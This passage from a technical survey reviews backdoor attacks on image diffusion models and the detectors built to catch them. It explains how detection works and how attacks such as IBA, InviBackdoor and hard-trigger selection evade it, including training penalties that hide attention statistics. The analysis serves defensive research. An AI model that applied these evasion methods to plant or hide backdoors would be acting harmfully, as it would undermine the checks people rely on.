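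TERD decides whether a model has a backdoor by examining the reconstructed trigger rather than the generated images. Mo and colleagues avoid relying on the images because TrojDiff can have many different target images, so triggered outputs need not be alike, and because a rough trigger may fail to produce the target at all. TERD uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution of noise with the trigger is from that of plain noise. If the trigger shifts the noise without changing its spread, a shift of $r_i$ in the $i$-th pixel value gives a divergence of $r_i^2/2$. A trigger that covers the whole picture raises the average of these divergences, and a small patch raises their variance. On a clean model, the reconstructed trigger should be near zero, so both the average and the variance should be low.

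TERD's perfect score on CIFAR-10 came from tests on four triggers. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion used the grey box and the stop sign, and TrojDiff used a checkerboard patch and a blended image of Hello Kitty. TrojDiff's targets were horses, handwritten sevens and Mickey Mouse. The CIFAR-10 detector also made no errors on two face datasets. Reconstructing a trigger took between 11 and 25 minutes, less than 1% of the model's training time.

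### Why a rough reconstruction can be enough

TERD's perfect results don't mean that it recovered the triggers accurately. On BadDiffusion, its reconstructions were on average 20.7 away from the true triggers, compared with 32.9 for Elijah. These distances cover all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and they mean little without the length of the trigger vector, which is how far an all-zero reconstruction would be from the trigger.

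To test an input, TERD checks whether the noise fits the reconstructed trigger $\hat r$ better than it fits plain noise. If the trigger doesn't change the spread, this amounts to asking whether the sample lies closer to $\hat r$ than to zero. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the error rates are

$$\text{false alarms}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\hat r\rVert}{2}\right),\qquad \text{misses}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2-\lVert r\rVert^2}{2\lVert\hat r\rVert}\right)$$

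The detector catches more than half of the triggered samples as long as its reconstruction is closer to the true trigger than an empty pattern is. For example, if the true trigger has length 30, and the reconstruction has length 25 and is a distance of 20 from the true trigger, the miss rate is $\Phi(-10)$, which is effectively zero. The two patterns might still look quite different to a person.

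Some attacks are easy to detect at the input even without reconstructing the trigger. Mo and colleagues blended TrojDiff's triggers with the noise using a coefficient of 0.6. If this coefficient scales the noise over the whole picture, the squared pixel values of a triggered input add up to at most about 1,600, compared with about 3,072, give or take 80, for plain noise. A program that only adds up squares would then separate the two perfectly, and it would be a useful baseline for any input-level test on noise.

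### Hard triggers and the reply from PureDiffusion

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, found that Elijah's reconstructions became much worse when the trigger's size or shape changed. With a large stop sign as the trigger and a hat as the target, the pattern Elijah reconstructed never produced the hat. Truong and Le attributed this to Elijah's reliance on a single denoising step and extended the search to several steps.

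This requires knowing how strongly the trigger shifts the network's output at each step. For BadDiffusion, they derived the same formula as $d(t)$ above and pointed out that it doesn't depend on the trigger. A defender can therefore copy the suspicious model, plant a second backdoor with a known trigger $\hat\delta$, and measure the strength at each step:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\cdot\hat\delta}{\lVert\hat\delta\rVert^2}$$

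where $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the network's output. The search then looks for an unknown trigger that causes shifts of these strengths over the first 10 steps. With the large stop sign and the hat, PureDiffusion's pattern produced the target in 69% of trials. It matched or beat Elijah's ASR on all ten pairs of trigger and target. The rates are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests only 16 images per pair, so 69% would be 11 out of 16 and have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 41% to 89%.

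In the 2025 version, the same two researchers search for the trigger in this way and then refine it with a step much like TERD's, which compares the network's outputs for two noise samples. The detector then flags a model if the images generated with the reconstructed trigger are unusually alike or the trigger is unusually far from plain noise. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* compares this detector with Elijah and TERD on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. Each cell below gives the share of backdoored models that the method caught, first with the attacks' usual triggers and then with hard ones.

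| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 89% / 25% | 96% / 12% | 100% / 93% |
| TrojDiff | 43% / 16% | 93% / 65% | 100% / 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | 12% / 8% | 89% / 6% | 100% / 76% |

TERD's drop from 96% to 12% on BadDiffusion is the clearest evidence that its perfect score depended on the triggers used in its tests. The hard triggers were visible pictures, such as warning signs and a larger stop sign, and the attack could use them without changing its training.

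It is unclear what makes a trigger hard to reconstruct. TERD's reconstruction of one warning sign produced the target in 97% of trials when the target was a cat, but never when it was a hat, so the difficulty depends on the target as well as the trigger. It may also depend on how well the backdoor formed, since all three methods did worse at low poisoning ratios. Estimating how often TERD fails would require testing many trigger-target pairs, but the 2025 experiments cover only eight triggers and two targets.

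PureDiffusion also needs more information than its threat model allows. The defender supposedly knows nothing about the attack, but the formula for $\lambda_t$ differs between BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. Planting a second backdoor doesn't solve this, because the defender must still choose which attack to plant. Running the search once for each known attack would be reasonable, but each extra search adds another chance of a false alarm. The paper also describes a "gray-box" version for defenders without the model's weights, but that version trains a copy of the model and computes gradients through it, so in practice it needs the weights too.

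### Attacks on PureDiffusion's two features

The 2025 paper tests PureDiffusion against two attack strategies, each of which undermines one of its checks. The first uses three different targets, so triggered images are no longer all alike. The image check caught only 52% of these backdoored models, while the trigger check caught 97%. The second keeps triggers small enough to resemble ordinary noise, and the trigger check caught only 24% of these models, while the image check caught 97%. The combined detector caught about 97% or 98% in both cases.

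The false alarm rates for the combined detector can't be right as described, because a detector that flags a model whenever either check does must have at least as many false alarms as each check alone. In the test with several targets, the image check wrongly flagged 6.8% of clean models, but the combined detector reportedly flagged only 1.1%. In the test with small triggers, the trigger check wrongly flagged 7.1% and the combined detector reportedly flagged 0.8%. Either the combined detector used stricter thresholds, in which case its detection rates need explaining, or some of the figures are wrong.

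An attacker could also combine several targets with a small trigger, which the paper doesn't test. If each check caught the same share of models as it did against the strategy that weakened it, the two together would catch at most 76% of the models, or about 64% if their errors were independent. These are rough estimates, because a small trigger might make it harder to plant three targets.

### Triggers too faint to see

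InviBackdoor hides its trigger from people by limiting the size of each value to a bound, $C$, but a detector can still combine the evidence from all the pixels. If the attack pushes every value to the bound, a CIFAR-10 trigger has a length of $C\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55C$. With a bound of 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the length is 5.5. A detector that reconstructed this trigger perfectly would misclassify only about 0.3% of plain samples and 0.3% of triggered ones. Invisibility to people therefore doesn't protect a trigger from TERD's input test if TERD can reconstruct it.

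InviBackdoor may be difficult for Elijah to detect for a different reason. Li and colleagues build their attack for the deterministic sampler DDIM, so at the first denoising step their formula gives a shift of almost exactly 1 instead of BadDiffusion's 0.5. The backdoored network should then output $\epsilon+r$ when given $\epsilon+r$, as would a clean network that simply copied its input. In this idealized case, the step Elijah examines contains no sign of the backdoor.

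This would explain why Elijah had no effect on InviBackdoor in BackdoorDM's tests, but it can't be the whole explanation. The same reasoning applies to VillanDiffusion models attacked for deterministic samplers, yet An and colleagues reported that Elijah detected all of theirs. Real networks don't copy shifted noise perfectly, and a large visible trigger may leave a trace that a faint one doesn't. TERD should be less affected, because its formula allows any shift and it also uses later steps. But its model-level features shrink faster than the trigger does: halving the trigger cuts the average divergence to a quarter and the variance to a sixteenth. This fits the trigger check's poor result on small triggers.

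Li and colleagues also describe a trigger that varies from sample to sample, designed to evade detectors that look for one universal pattern. They draw the trigger from a normal distribution with mean $\delta$ and variance 1 and add it to ordinary noise. Taken literally, this doubles the variance of the starting noise, so the squares of its values add up to about 6,100 instead of 3,072. Unless the software rescales the noise, even the simple program that adds up squares would catch every triggered sample.

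### A trigger that is not in the starting noise

All three detectors assume that the trigger is in the starting noise, but the conditional version of InviBackdoor puts it in the input photograph. It attacks an image-editing model that takes a photograph, a mask marking the area to change, and a text instruction. A small network adds a faint pattern to the unmasked part of the photograph, and the model then produces the attacker's target regardless of the instruction. The starting noise is ordinary, so a detector that searches for a shift in it could work perfectly and still classify the model as clean.

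This differs from the inpainting attack that An and colleagues used to test Elijah. That attack, BadDiffusion, plants the same noise trigger whether the model later generates pictures or repairs them, so Elijah can find the trigger in the usual way.

A defender could instead look for a small change to the photograph that makes the model ignore its instructions. However, the attacker's network creates a different pattern for each photograph and mask, so there may be no single trigger to reconstruct. The defender could search one photograph at a time, but small changes to an image can also mislead clean models. The defender would have to show that a backdoored model needs an unusually small change compared with clean editing models.

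### How well prepared the attackers were

The table places these tests on the four-level scale of adaptiveness. At level 1 the attacker used no knowledge of the detector, and at level 3 the attacker optimized against it.

| Attack | Assumption it removes | Level |
|---|---|---|
| InviBackdoor, fixed trigger | A person can see the trigger | 1 |
| InviBackdoor, conditional version | The trigger is in the starting noise | 1 |
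| Hard pictures, against Elijah and TERD | A short search finds the trigger | Between 1 and 3 |
| Both attacks in the Elijah paper | The first step shows the shift | 3, by the defense's own developers |
| Scaled trigger in the TERD paper | Triggered noise is far from plain noise | A simple form of 3 |
| Several targets or a small trigger, against PureDiffusion | Triggered images are alike, or the trigger is far from plain noise | A simple form of 3, for one feature at a time |

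InviBackdoor is only at level 1 because its training contains no term aimed at Elijah, which makes Elijah's failure against it more serious. UIBDiffusion claims to evade both Elijah and TERD. It also belongs at level 1 if its trigger was optimized only to be effective and hard to see. It would reach level 3 only if the optimization had used the detectors' scores.

The hard pictures are difficult to classify because their developers chose them for being hard to reconstruct. An attacker could do the same by training a few models with different pictures, running TERD on each and uploading one that it misses. Each search takes less than half an hour, so this would add little work beyond the training. The attacker needs no new attack method, so a detector that fails on common pictures gives little protection even from someone with modest skills.

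None of the tests in the table trains a trigger and a model together to evade TERD's or PureDiffusion's score. PureDiffusion's near-perfect results therefore show that it withstands several simple attempts at evasion, but not that it would withstand an attacker who optimized against both of its checks.

### What a fainter trigger costs the attacker

In the TERD paper's adaptive test, Mo and colleagues multiplied each trigger by a number between 0 and 1. Detection worsened only when the trigger was extremely faint, such as at a tenth of its original strength for TrojDiff. At that point, the attack also severely damaged the images the model generated from plain noise. They conclude that a person would notice the damage even without TERD.

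There is a mathematical reason for this. A backdoored model has to tell triggered noise from plain noise, and it can't do so better than the best possible statistical test. Suppose it produces the target for a share $f$ of plain samples. For a fixed trigger of length $\lVert r\rVert$ that leaves the spread unchanged, the ASR can't exceed

$$\Phi\!\left(\lVert r\rVert+\Phi^{-1}(f)\right)$$

If the attacker accepts the target in 1% of ordinary pictures, the limits are as follows.

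| Length of the trigger | Highest possible ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.6% |

The same numbers show how many triggered samples an ideal input-level detector would catch at a 1% false alarm rate. A noise trigger that works reliably is therefore always detectable in principle, and the attacker can only make it hard to find. This limit applies to detecting triggered noise, but a defender examining a downloaded model has no triggered samples and depends entirely on searching for the trigger.

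The limit also leaves the attacker a lot of room, because a trigger of length 5 has an average strength of only 0.09 per pixel on CIFAR-10. A grey box is a poor choice for a faint trigger, so scaling it down probably damages the model long before the box reaches this limit. An optimized pattern may do better, so Mo and colleagues' test doesn't show how much a more careful attacker would damage the model by making the trigger hard to detect.

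The measured effect of faint triggers on attack performance varies widely. InviBackdoor had the worst target error and FID of the noise attacks in BackdoorDM. UIBDiffusion succeeded less often than VillanDiffusion on CIFAR-10, but TooBad, whose trigger is also faint, succeeded more often than either. A trigger can therefore be hard for people to see without reducing ASR, although these figures don't show whether TooBad also evades the detectors.

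An attacker can also strengthen a weak backdoor after training by using PureDiffusion's search to improve the trigger. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* reports that the original trigger reached an ASR of about 90% after 100 passes through the training data, while the improved one reached 100% after 20. The improved trigger matched the original's best result after only 5 passes. So a model that seems harmless when an evaluator tests it with the original trigger may still contain a usable backdoor. The search has no term that keeps the improved trigger faint, so an attacker who also wanted stealth would have to add one.

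## Detectors that read attention or compare outputs, and how they are evaded

A trigger in the prompt leaves the starting noise unchanged, so Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion have nothing to reconstruct. Detectors for text triggers examine the model's attention during generation or compare the finished images. T2IShield checks whether the attention maps of all the words in a prompt look alike, which a trigger word tends to cause. UFID adds words to a prompt and compares the resulting images, relying on triggered prompts to keep producing similar ones. Both detectors work well when the trigger takes over the whole image, but much worse when it changes only part of the image or when the attacker trains the model to suppress the similarity they measure.

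### How T2IShield scores a prompt

If the prompt asks for a dog on a beach, the attention map for "dog" is normally strongest where the dog will appear, and the map for "beach" where the sand will be. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger such as "latte" gives all the maps nearly the same structure, which they call the assimilation phenomenon. They attribute this to the trigger having to suppress the other words to produce the attacker's picture.

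FTT, the simpler of T2IShield's two detectors, measures how much the maps differ. It averages each word's map over all the denoising steps to get $M^{(i)}$, and then averages these over the $L$ words to get $\bar M$. The score is

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences over the whole map. FTT flags a prompt if $F$ is below 2.5.

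As a made-up example, suppose the picture has only four regions and the prompt only two words that matter.

| Prompt | Map of "dog" | Map of "beach" | Mean map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2, 0, 2, 2 | 3.46 |
| Triggered | 3, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 2, 2 | 1.00 |

For the ordinary prompt, each map differs from the mean by 2 in three regions, so its distance from the mean is $\sqrt{12}\approx3.46$. For the triggered prompt, each map differs from the mean by 1 in a single region, so its distance is 1. FTT would flag only the triggered prompt.

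A single number can't show where the maps differ. CDA, the second detector, therefore computes a covariance matrix, which records which regions grow stronger or weaker together from one word to the next. It then classifies the result with a trained linear classifier. This helps with VillanDiffusion, because its triggers give the maps a common structure but leave differences in strength, which keeps $F$ closer to normal. On VillanDiffusion, CDA's F1 was 86.9% and FTT's was 78.0%. On Rickrolling, FTT did slightly better.

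Once T2IShield has located a trigger, it edits the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tested two existing editing methods on 16 triggers. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, reduced ASR from 97% to 1%. It also made the pictures more like those generated from trigger-free prompts, raising the average similarity from 0.52 to 0.85. UCE, which edits cross-attention, reduced ASR to 20% but left the similarity at 0.53 because it damaged the pictures. If FTT and CDA both miss a trigger, T2IShield doesn't edit the model and the backdoor remains.

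### How UFID compares pictures

UFID needs only prompts and finished pictures, so even a customer of a paid service could use it. Guan and colleagues reason that the picture from an ordinary prompt depends on the whole input, so changing the input changes the picture. When a prompt contains a trigger, the picture depends mainly on that trigger, which usually survives a small change.

To test a prompt, UFID makes several copies and appends a random, unrelated phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". The model then generates an image from the original prompt and from each extended copy. UFID builds a graph that links every pair of images, with each link weighted by the similarity of the two. The graph is dense when the images are generally alike, and UFID flags the prompt if the density exceeds a threshold. A prompt with a Rickrolling trigger would keep producing Rick Astley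 whatever the added phrase, whereas "a dog on a beach" would produce a different scene each time.

Guan and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but the theorem assumes that clean pictures vary more than triggered ones by a certain margin. This assumption is reasonable if the backdoor's target is a fixed image. It fails if the backdoor only turns dogs into cats, because the rest of the scene can vary as much as usual.

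### A sentence structure as the trigger

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents IBA, an attack designed to remove both regularities at once. The same four researchers had built the T2IShield detector. IBA alters only the text encoder, training a student copy against a frozen teacher, as Rickrolling does. Its trigger is a grammatical pattern rather than a fixed word or character.

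The main trigger pattern is a determiner (a word such as "the" or "his"), noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition and noun. GPT-4o wrote sentences that fit it, such as "The man in the suit walks toward office" and "This cat in the yard chased after butterfly". On a backdoored model, either sentence could produce an image of the Eiffel Tower lit up at midnight, one of the four targets in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues chose this pattern because it was the rarest in DiffusionDB that still gave readable prompts, so few users would type it by accident.

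To keep the student from learning to respond to the subjects of these sentences instead of their structure, Zhang and colleagues swapped, added or deleted words in each sentence and trained the student to encode the altered versions normally. As a result, adding a single word can disable the trigger. This helps the attack evade UFID, because when UFID appends "Iron Man" to a triggered prompt, the prompt no longer fits the pattern and the model generates varied, ordinary pictures.

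T2IShield requires a different measure, because the attention maps of the unaltered prompt could still look alike. IBA therefore adds a penalty to the training loss. For each prompt, the attacker computes the covariance matrix of the attention maps, the statistic on which CDA relies. The penalty compares the matrices $C_i$ of clean prompts with the matrices $\hat C_i$ of triggered ones through the kernel maximum mean discrepancy:

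$$D^2=\operatorname{avg}\,k(C_i,C_j)+\operatorname{avg}\,k(\hat C_i,\hat C_j)-2\operatorname{avg}\,k(C_i,\hat C_j)$$

The kernel $k$ is near 1 for similar matrices and near 0 for very different ones. If the clean and triggered matrices have the same distribution, the three averages cancel and the penalty is zero. The full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda D^2$$

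where the first term preserves the encoding of ordinary prompts and the second moves triggered prompts toward the target.

Aligning the covariance matrices should mislead FTT as well as CDA. The diagonal entries of a prompt's matrix add up to

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F^2$$

which contains the same distances as $F$, only squared. Zhang and colleagues had first tried to penalize $F$ directly, but the training struggled to converge. They suspect that one number per prompt gives the training too little information and is too sensitive to noise.

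On the four-level scale of adaptiveness, IBA is at level 3 against T2IShield because it optimizes the detector's statistic. It is also at level 3 against UFID, though in a simpler form, because the altered sentences exploit UFID's method but the loss doesn't include UFID's score.

### What the detectors caught

Zhang and colleagues trained four backdoors with each of five attacks and tested each backdoor on 100 triggered prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector flagged.

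| Model | FID | ASR | UFID | FTT | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 20.82 | 97.50% | 0.75% | 3.00% | 0.50% |
| EvilEdit | 19.11 | 75.75% | 4.00% | 4.00% | 1.00% |
| BadT2I | 18.34 | 65.50% | 40.50% | 10.00% | 6.00% |
| Rickrolling | 72.05 | 97.25% | 64.25% | 88.75% | 78.75% |
| VillanDiffusion | 20.33 | 99.50% | 86.25% | 96.75% | 93.75% |
| Clean Stable Diffusion | 19.08 | – | 15.42% | 9.64% | 6.34% |

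IBA succeeded about as often as Rickrolling, but FTT flagged only 12 of its 400 prompts, compared with 355 of Rickrolling's. Rickrolling's FID of 72 suggests that this version of the attack badly damaged the model, which might have made it unusually easy to catch. But VillanDiffusion's FID was close to the clean model's, and all three detectors caught it even more often than they caught Rickrolling.

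When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty, IBA's ASR and FTT's detection rate were both close to 100%. A sentence structure alone therefore gives no protection against a detector that reads attention. With $\lambda=0.01$, the ASR stayed close to 100% and FTT's detection rate fell almost to zero. Larger values of $\lambda$ lowered the ASR and made the attack easier to detect, perhaps because too strong a penalty kept training from converging.

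The training history shows the same effect. During the first 60 passes through the data, the backdoor formed and FTT's detection rate rose. Over the next 540 passes, the detection rate fell while the backdoor kept working. Planting one backdoor took about 22 minutes, so evading FTT required little time, and it barely reduced attack success. Hiding the change in acceptance rate from SpecGuard had also destroyed the backdoor, but the similar attention maps that FTT looks for seem to be a side effect that the attacker can train away.

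A second experiment kept the penalty but left out the altered sentences. UFID then caught 100% of the triggered prompts, while T2IShield's two detectors, FTT and CDA, caught 3.5% and 0.5%. Some ordinary prompts also set off the backdoor. So the backdoor evades T2IShield because of the penalty and UFID because of the altered sentences.

For the complete attack, the paper reports a UFID detection rate of 0.75% in the main comparison but 14.5% in the experiment on altered sentences, although the ASR, FTT and CDA results are the same in both. Zhang and colleagues claim that more than 98% of IBA's prompts evade detection on average. With the higher UFID figure, the average would be 94%. UFID performs badly either way, but the difference affects how to read the clean model's row.

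IBA's sensitivity to small changes also suggests rewording every prompt as a simple defense. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing characters with lookalikes, replacing words with synonyms and then making random changes. This reduced IBA's ASR to 35.5% and Rickrolling's to 0%. One likely reason for the difference is that a synonym for a noun is usually another noun, so the prompt keeps its structure. The rewording also reduced the CLIP score of ordinary prompts from 23.4 to 13.3, too great a loss for a working service.

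### Detection rates below the clean model's

All three detectors flagged a smaller share of IBA's prompts than the table lists for clean Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues never define the clean row, but it probably gives the false alarm rate on a model without a backdoor. FTT's 9.64% in that row is close to the roughly 8% implied by its precision and recall on Rickrolling in the T2IShield tests, where the clean prompts came from DiffusionDB. The row must also come from a different set of prompts, because any rate measured on 400 prompts is a multiple of 0.25%, and none of the row's three rates is.

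If that reading is right, IBA's rates may be low because the penalty overshot and pushed $F$ for triggered prompts above the values typical of normal prompts. A two-sided test, which also flags unusually high values of $F$, might then catch them.

A simpler explanation is that the clean prompts were more varied. IBA's test prompts are all short sentences with the same structure, while real users' prompts range from two words to long lists of styles and artists. More varied prompts produce more extreme scores, including more below FTT's threshold. EvilEdit supports this explanation because its detection rates are also below the clean row for all three detectors, although it was not trained to make its prompts look normal.

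A rough estimate of what a two-sided test could gain assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the defender keeps the total false alarm rates in the clean row but splits them equally between the two sides. If IBA's scores have the same spread as clean ones but are shifted toward the safe side, two-sided tests would catch about 15% of its prompts with FTT, 21% with CDA and 50% with UFID. If IBA's scores have the same average as clean ones and are only less spread out, all three would catch less than 2%. The 50% for UFID also depends on its detection rate of 0.75% being correct. If the correct rate is 14.5%, IBA's prompts score almost the same as clean ones on UFID, with no overshoot to detect.

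A later test was more encouraging for FTT. In "Dynamic Attention Analysis", Wang and colleagues compared triggered sentences, such as "The child at table drew on big paper", with clean reordered versions, such as "The child drew on big paper at table". FTT's AUC on these pairs was 94%, even though its fixed threshold caught almost none of the triggered sentences. So the penalty hadn't made the scores of triggered and clean prompts identical.

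The paper doesn't report whether the triggered scores were lower or higher than the clean ones. Under the same assumptions of normal distributions and equal spread, an AUC of 94% means the averages are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. At a false alarm rate of 10%, a two-sided test would then catch about 71% of IBA's prompts in either case, and a one-sided test in the correct direction would catch about 82%.

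These figures apply only when the clean prompts are as uniform as the triggered ones. For a public service, whose users type all kinds of prompts, the gain would probably be closer to the 15% in the first calculation. Researchers could check this by running IBA's test sentences through the clean model and plotting their scores beside those from the backdoored model.

UFID now looks for pictures that change unusually little when words are added to the prompt, but it could also look for pictures that change unusually much, such as when one added word turns the Eiffel Tower into a dog in a yard. UFID's density obscures such a change because it averages over all pairs of pictures. The original prompt and 15 extended copies give 120 pairs, and only 15 of them include the original picture. A separate score for how much the original picture differs from the rest would measure the change directly,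 although some clean prompts probably also produce very different pictures when "Iron Man" is added.

### Targets that leave most of the picture alone

None of the three detectors flagged more than 4% of EvilEdit's triggered prompts, even though EvilEdit made no attempt to evade them. This could be partly because the attack failed on about a quarter of those prompts, which would leave little to detect. But even if every triggered prompt that FTT flagged was a successful attack, FTT would have caught only about 5% of the successful attacks.

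A better threshold wouldn't help much either. In the tests of Dynamic Attention Analysis, FTT's AUC on EvilEdit was 57% and UFID's was 53%, little better than guessing. FTT therefore separates EvilEdit's prompts from clean ones far less well than it separates IBA's, although only IBA was designed to evade it. An attacker who only wants to replace an object may not need IBA's penalty to evade FTT.

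The best evidence that the target matters comes from CBACT2I, an attack by Jiang and colleagues that splits a backdoor between a text encoder and a denoising network. They tested it with a fixed image and with Van Gogh's style as the target, and likewise compared the whole-prompt and added-attribute versions of Rickrolling. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores.

| Detector | CBACT2I, fixed image | CBACT2I, style | Rickrolling, whole prompt | Rickrolling, added attribute |
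|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 97.52% | 14.29% | 97.56% | 15.69% |
| CDA | 93.61% | 13.79% | 95.16% | 13.54% |
| UFID | 87.22% | 16.52% | 88.50% | 17.01% |

The two attacks work differently, but their scores are almost the same when they have the same kind of target. Every score falls by at least 70 points when the target changes from the whole picture to its style. Jiang and colleagues explain that a fixed image or a replaced prompt lets the trigger control the entire output, whereas a style target leaves the main content to the user's other words. Those words keep distinct attention maps, and the pictures still change when UFID adds a phrase to the prompt.

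The F1 scores can't be read as detection rates, because only 60 of the 3,000 test prompts contained a trigger. FTT's 14.29% could mean that it caught 5 of the 60 with 5 false alarms, or 23 with 239 false alarms. The high scores are also surprising, because an F1 of 97.5% on this set allows at most 3 false alarms among the 2,940 clean prompts, or about 0.1%. In the original T2IShield tests on Rickrolling, FTT's false alarm rate at the same threshold was about 8%, which would limit F1 here to 34%. Perhaps Jiang and colleagues' clean prompts were much easier, or they calculated F1 on a more balanced sample. Zhai's AUCs for the two versions of Rickrolling don't depend on a threshold, and they also show a large drop for styles, so the main conclusion holds.

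Jiang and colleagues didn't include backdoors that replace objects in this comparison, but an experiment by Zhai helps explain why those also escape detection. Zhai measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level, before and after masking one word of the prompt. When the prompt contained a Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion trigger, masking an ordinary word barely changed coverage, because the trigger already determined the network's behavior. With BadT2I and EvilEdit, masking one clearly changed coverage, because the user's other words were still shaping the picture, which UFID assumes a trigger prevents.

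### Dynamic Attention Analysis

FTT averages the attention maps over the whole generation process, which discards their order. Dynamic Attention Analysis measures how the maps change from one step to the next. It focuses on a marker that the text encoder adds at the end of every prompt, whose embedding summarizes the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues found that with clean prompts, the marker's map changes faster than the average map of the other words early in denoising. They think this happens because attention moves from the summary to particular words. With triggered prompts, the marker's map changes more slowly.

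The simpler version, DAA-I, calculates

$$s=\sum_{t=3}^{5}\left[\lVert M_L^{t+1}-M_L^{t}\rVert_F-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\lVert M_i^{t+1}-M_i^{t}\rVert_F\right]$$

where $M_i^t$ is the map of word $i$ at step $t$ and $M_L^t$ is the map of the end marker. It flags the prompt if $s$ is at or below a threshold close to zero. The second version, DAA-S, treats the maps as parts of a connected system. It uses a differential equation to model how they influence one another and then makes the same comparison between the marker and the other words.

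Both versions finish after 5 or 6 of the usual 50 denoising steps, so a service could stop a suspicious request before the picture is finished. They took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.2 seconds for FTT and 47 seconds for UFID, which had to generate 15 pictures.

The AUCs, in percent, were as follows.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | IBA | EvilEdit | BadT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
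| FTT | 99.98 | 88.91 | 94.12 | 57.06 | 59.86 |
| CDA | 99.57 | 95.80 | 81.46 | 64.45 | 50.27 |
| UFID | 98.32 | 99.36 | 65.59 | 53.13 | 70.12 |
| DAA-I | 98.14 | 99.20 | 95.11 | 78.07 | 60.35 |
| DAA-S | 99.80 | 99.49 | 97.54 | 80.19 | 61.26 |

DAA-S improves most on EvilEdit, where it is 16 points ahead of the best older detector. On IBA, it is only 3 points ahead of FTT. IBA's penalty targeted the averaged maps, not their changes over time, so IBA is a level 2 test for DAA-S, which passed it. On BadT2I, both versions of Dynamic Attention Analysis did worse than UFID.

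A detector with an AUC of 80% can still miss most triggered prompts when its false alarm rate is kept low. Wang and colleagues observe that DAA-S scores are roughly normally distributed for each attack. If clean scores have the same spread, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would catch about 68% of IBA's triggered prompts, 13% of EvilEdit's and 3% of BadT2I's.

The choice of distance between attention maps also affects detection. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Frobenius norm in DAA-S with the structural similarity index, the AUC rose from 80% to 86% on EvilEdit and from 61% to 71% on BadT2I, but fell from 98% to 83% on IBA. They kept the Frobenius norm because it had the best average. A defender concerned mainly with replaced objects might prefer the structural similarity index.

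Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of EvilEdit. The usual edit covers all of the trigger prompt's embeddings, including the one for the end marker. The adaptive version leaves out the end marker in the hope that its attention will stay normal. This reduced ASR from 80% to 56%. Among the successful attacks, the AUC fell only slightly, from 78.6% to 74.3% for DAA-I and from 86.0% to 82.8% for DAA-S.

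Giving up 24 points of ASR for 3 or 4 points of AUC mainly shows that this was a poor attack, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that an attacker can't easily combine effectiveness with evasion. EvilEdit calculates its changes with a formula, so it has no training loop to which an attacker could add a penalty on $s$. IBA does have a training loop, and the team had already used it to add a penalty that hides attention statistics from T2IShield. Replacing that penalty with one that aligns the clean and triggered distributions of $s$ would be a much harder test. The new penalty would need only the first few denoising steps, so it would add little computation.

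### NaviT2I

NaviT2I measures how much each word matters to the network. It replaces the meaningful words of a prompt one at a time with an empty token and runs only the first denoising step. For the original prompt $c$ and a masked version $c'$, it calculates

$$\delta(c,c')=\sum_{\ell}\operatorname{mean}\left|A^{(\ell)}(c)-A^{(\ell)}(c')\right|$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$. In convolutional layers, it first averages the activations over the positions in the picture. If masking one word changes the activations far more than masking the others does, that word is probably a trigger.

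This method can detect a trigger that controls only part of the picture. When a backdoor turns a dog on a beach into a cat, the words describing the beach still affect the image, but the trigger may affect it more than any of them. In Zhai's measurements, masking the trigger had an unusually large effect for all four attacks tested, although the gap was smaller for BadT2I and EvilEdit than for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

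Zhai gives a theoretical reason for using only the first step. For a well-trained model, the difference two prompts can make to the noise estimate shrinks exponentially as the remaining noise decreases. Zhai also switched between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through generation. The final picture matched whichever prompt the model had received first, even when the model used that prompt for fewer steps.

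According to Zhai, NaviT2I improves average AUC and accuracy by 20% over the best earlier detector and takes 7% to 14% of the time needed to generate a picture. It also reportedly remains effective against several adaptive attacks. These are the developers' own results. Wizwand lists an AUC of 65.8% for NaviT2I on a personalization backdoor, so its performance probably varies considerably between attacks.

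NaviT2I should also be easier to use with newer generators. Zhai tested it on diffusion transformers, which replace the older denoising network with attention and linear layers, and reports that it outperformed the earlier detectors there too. NaviT2I needs only the activations of ordinary layers, and UFID needs only the generated images, so both can work without separate cross-attention layers. T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis need an attention map for each word. Some diffusion transformers process words and image regions together in the same attention layers, so a defender using either method would have to extract equivalent maps and set new thresholds.

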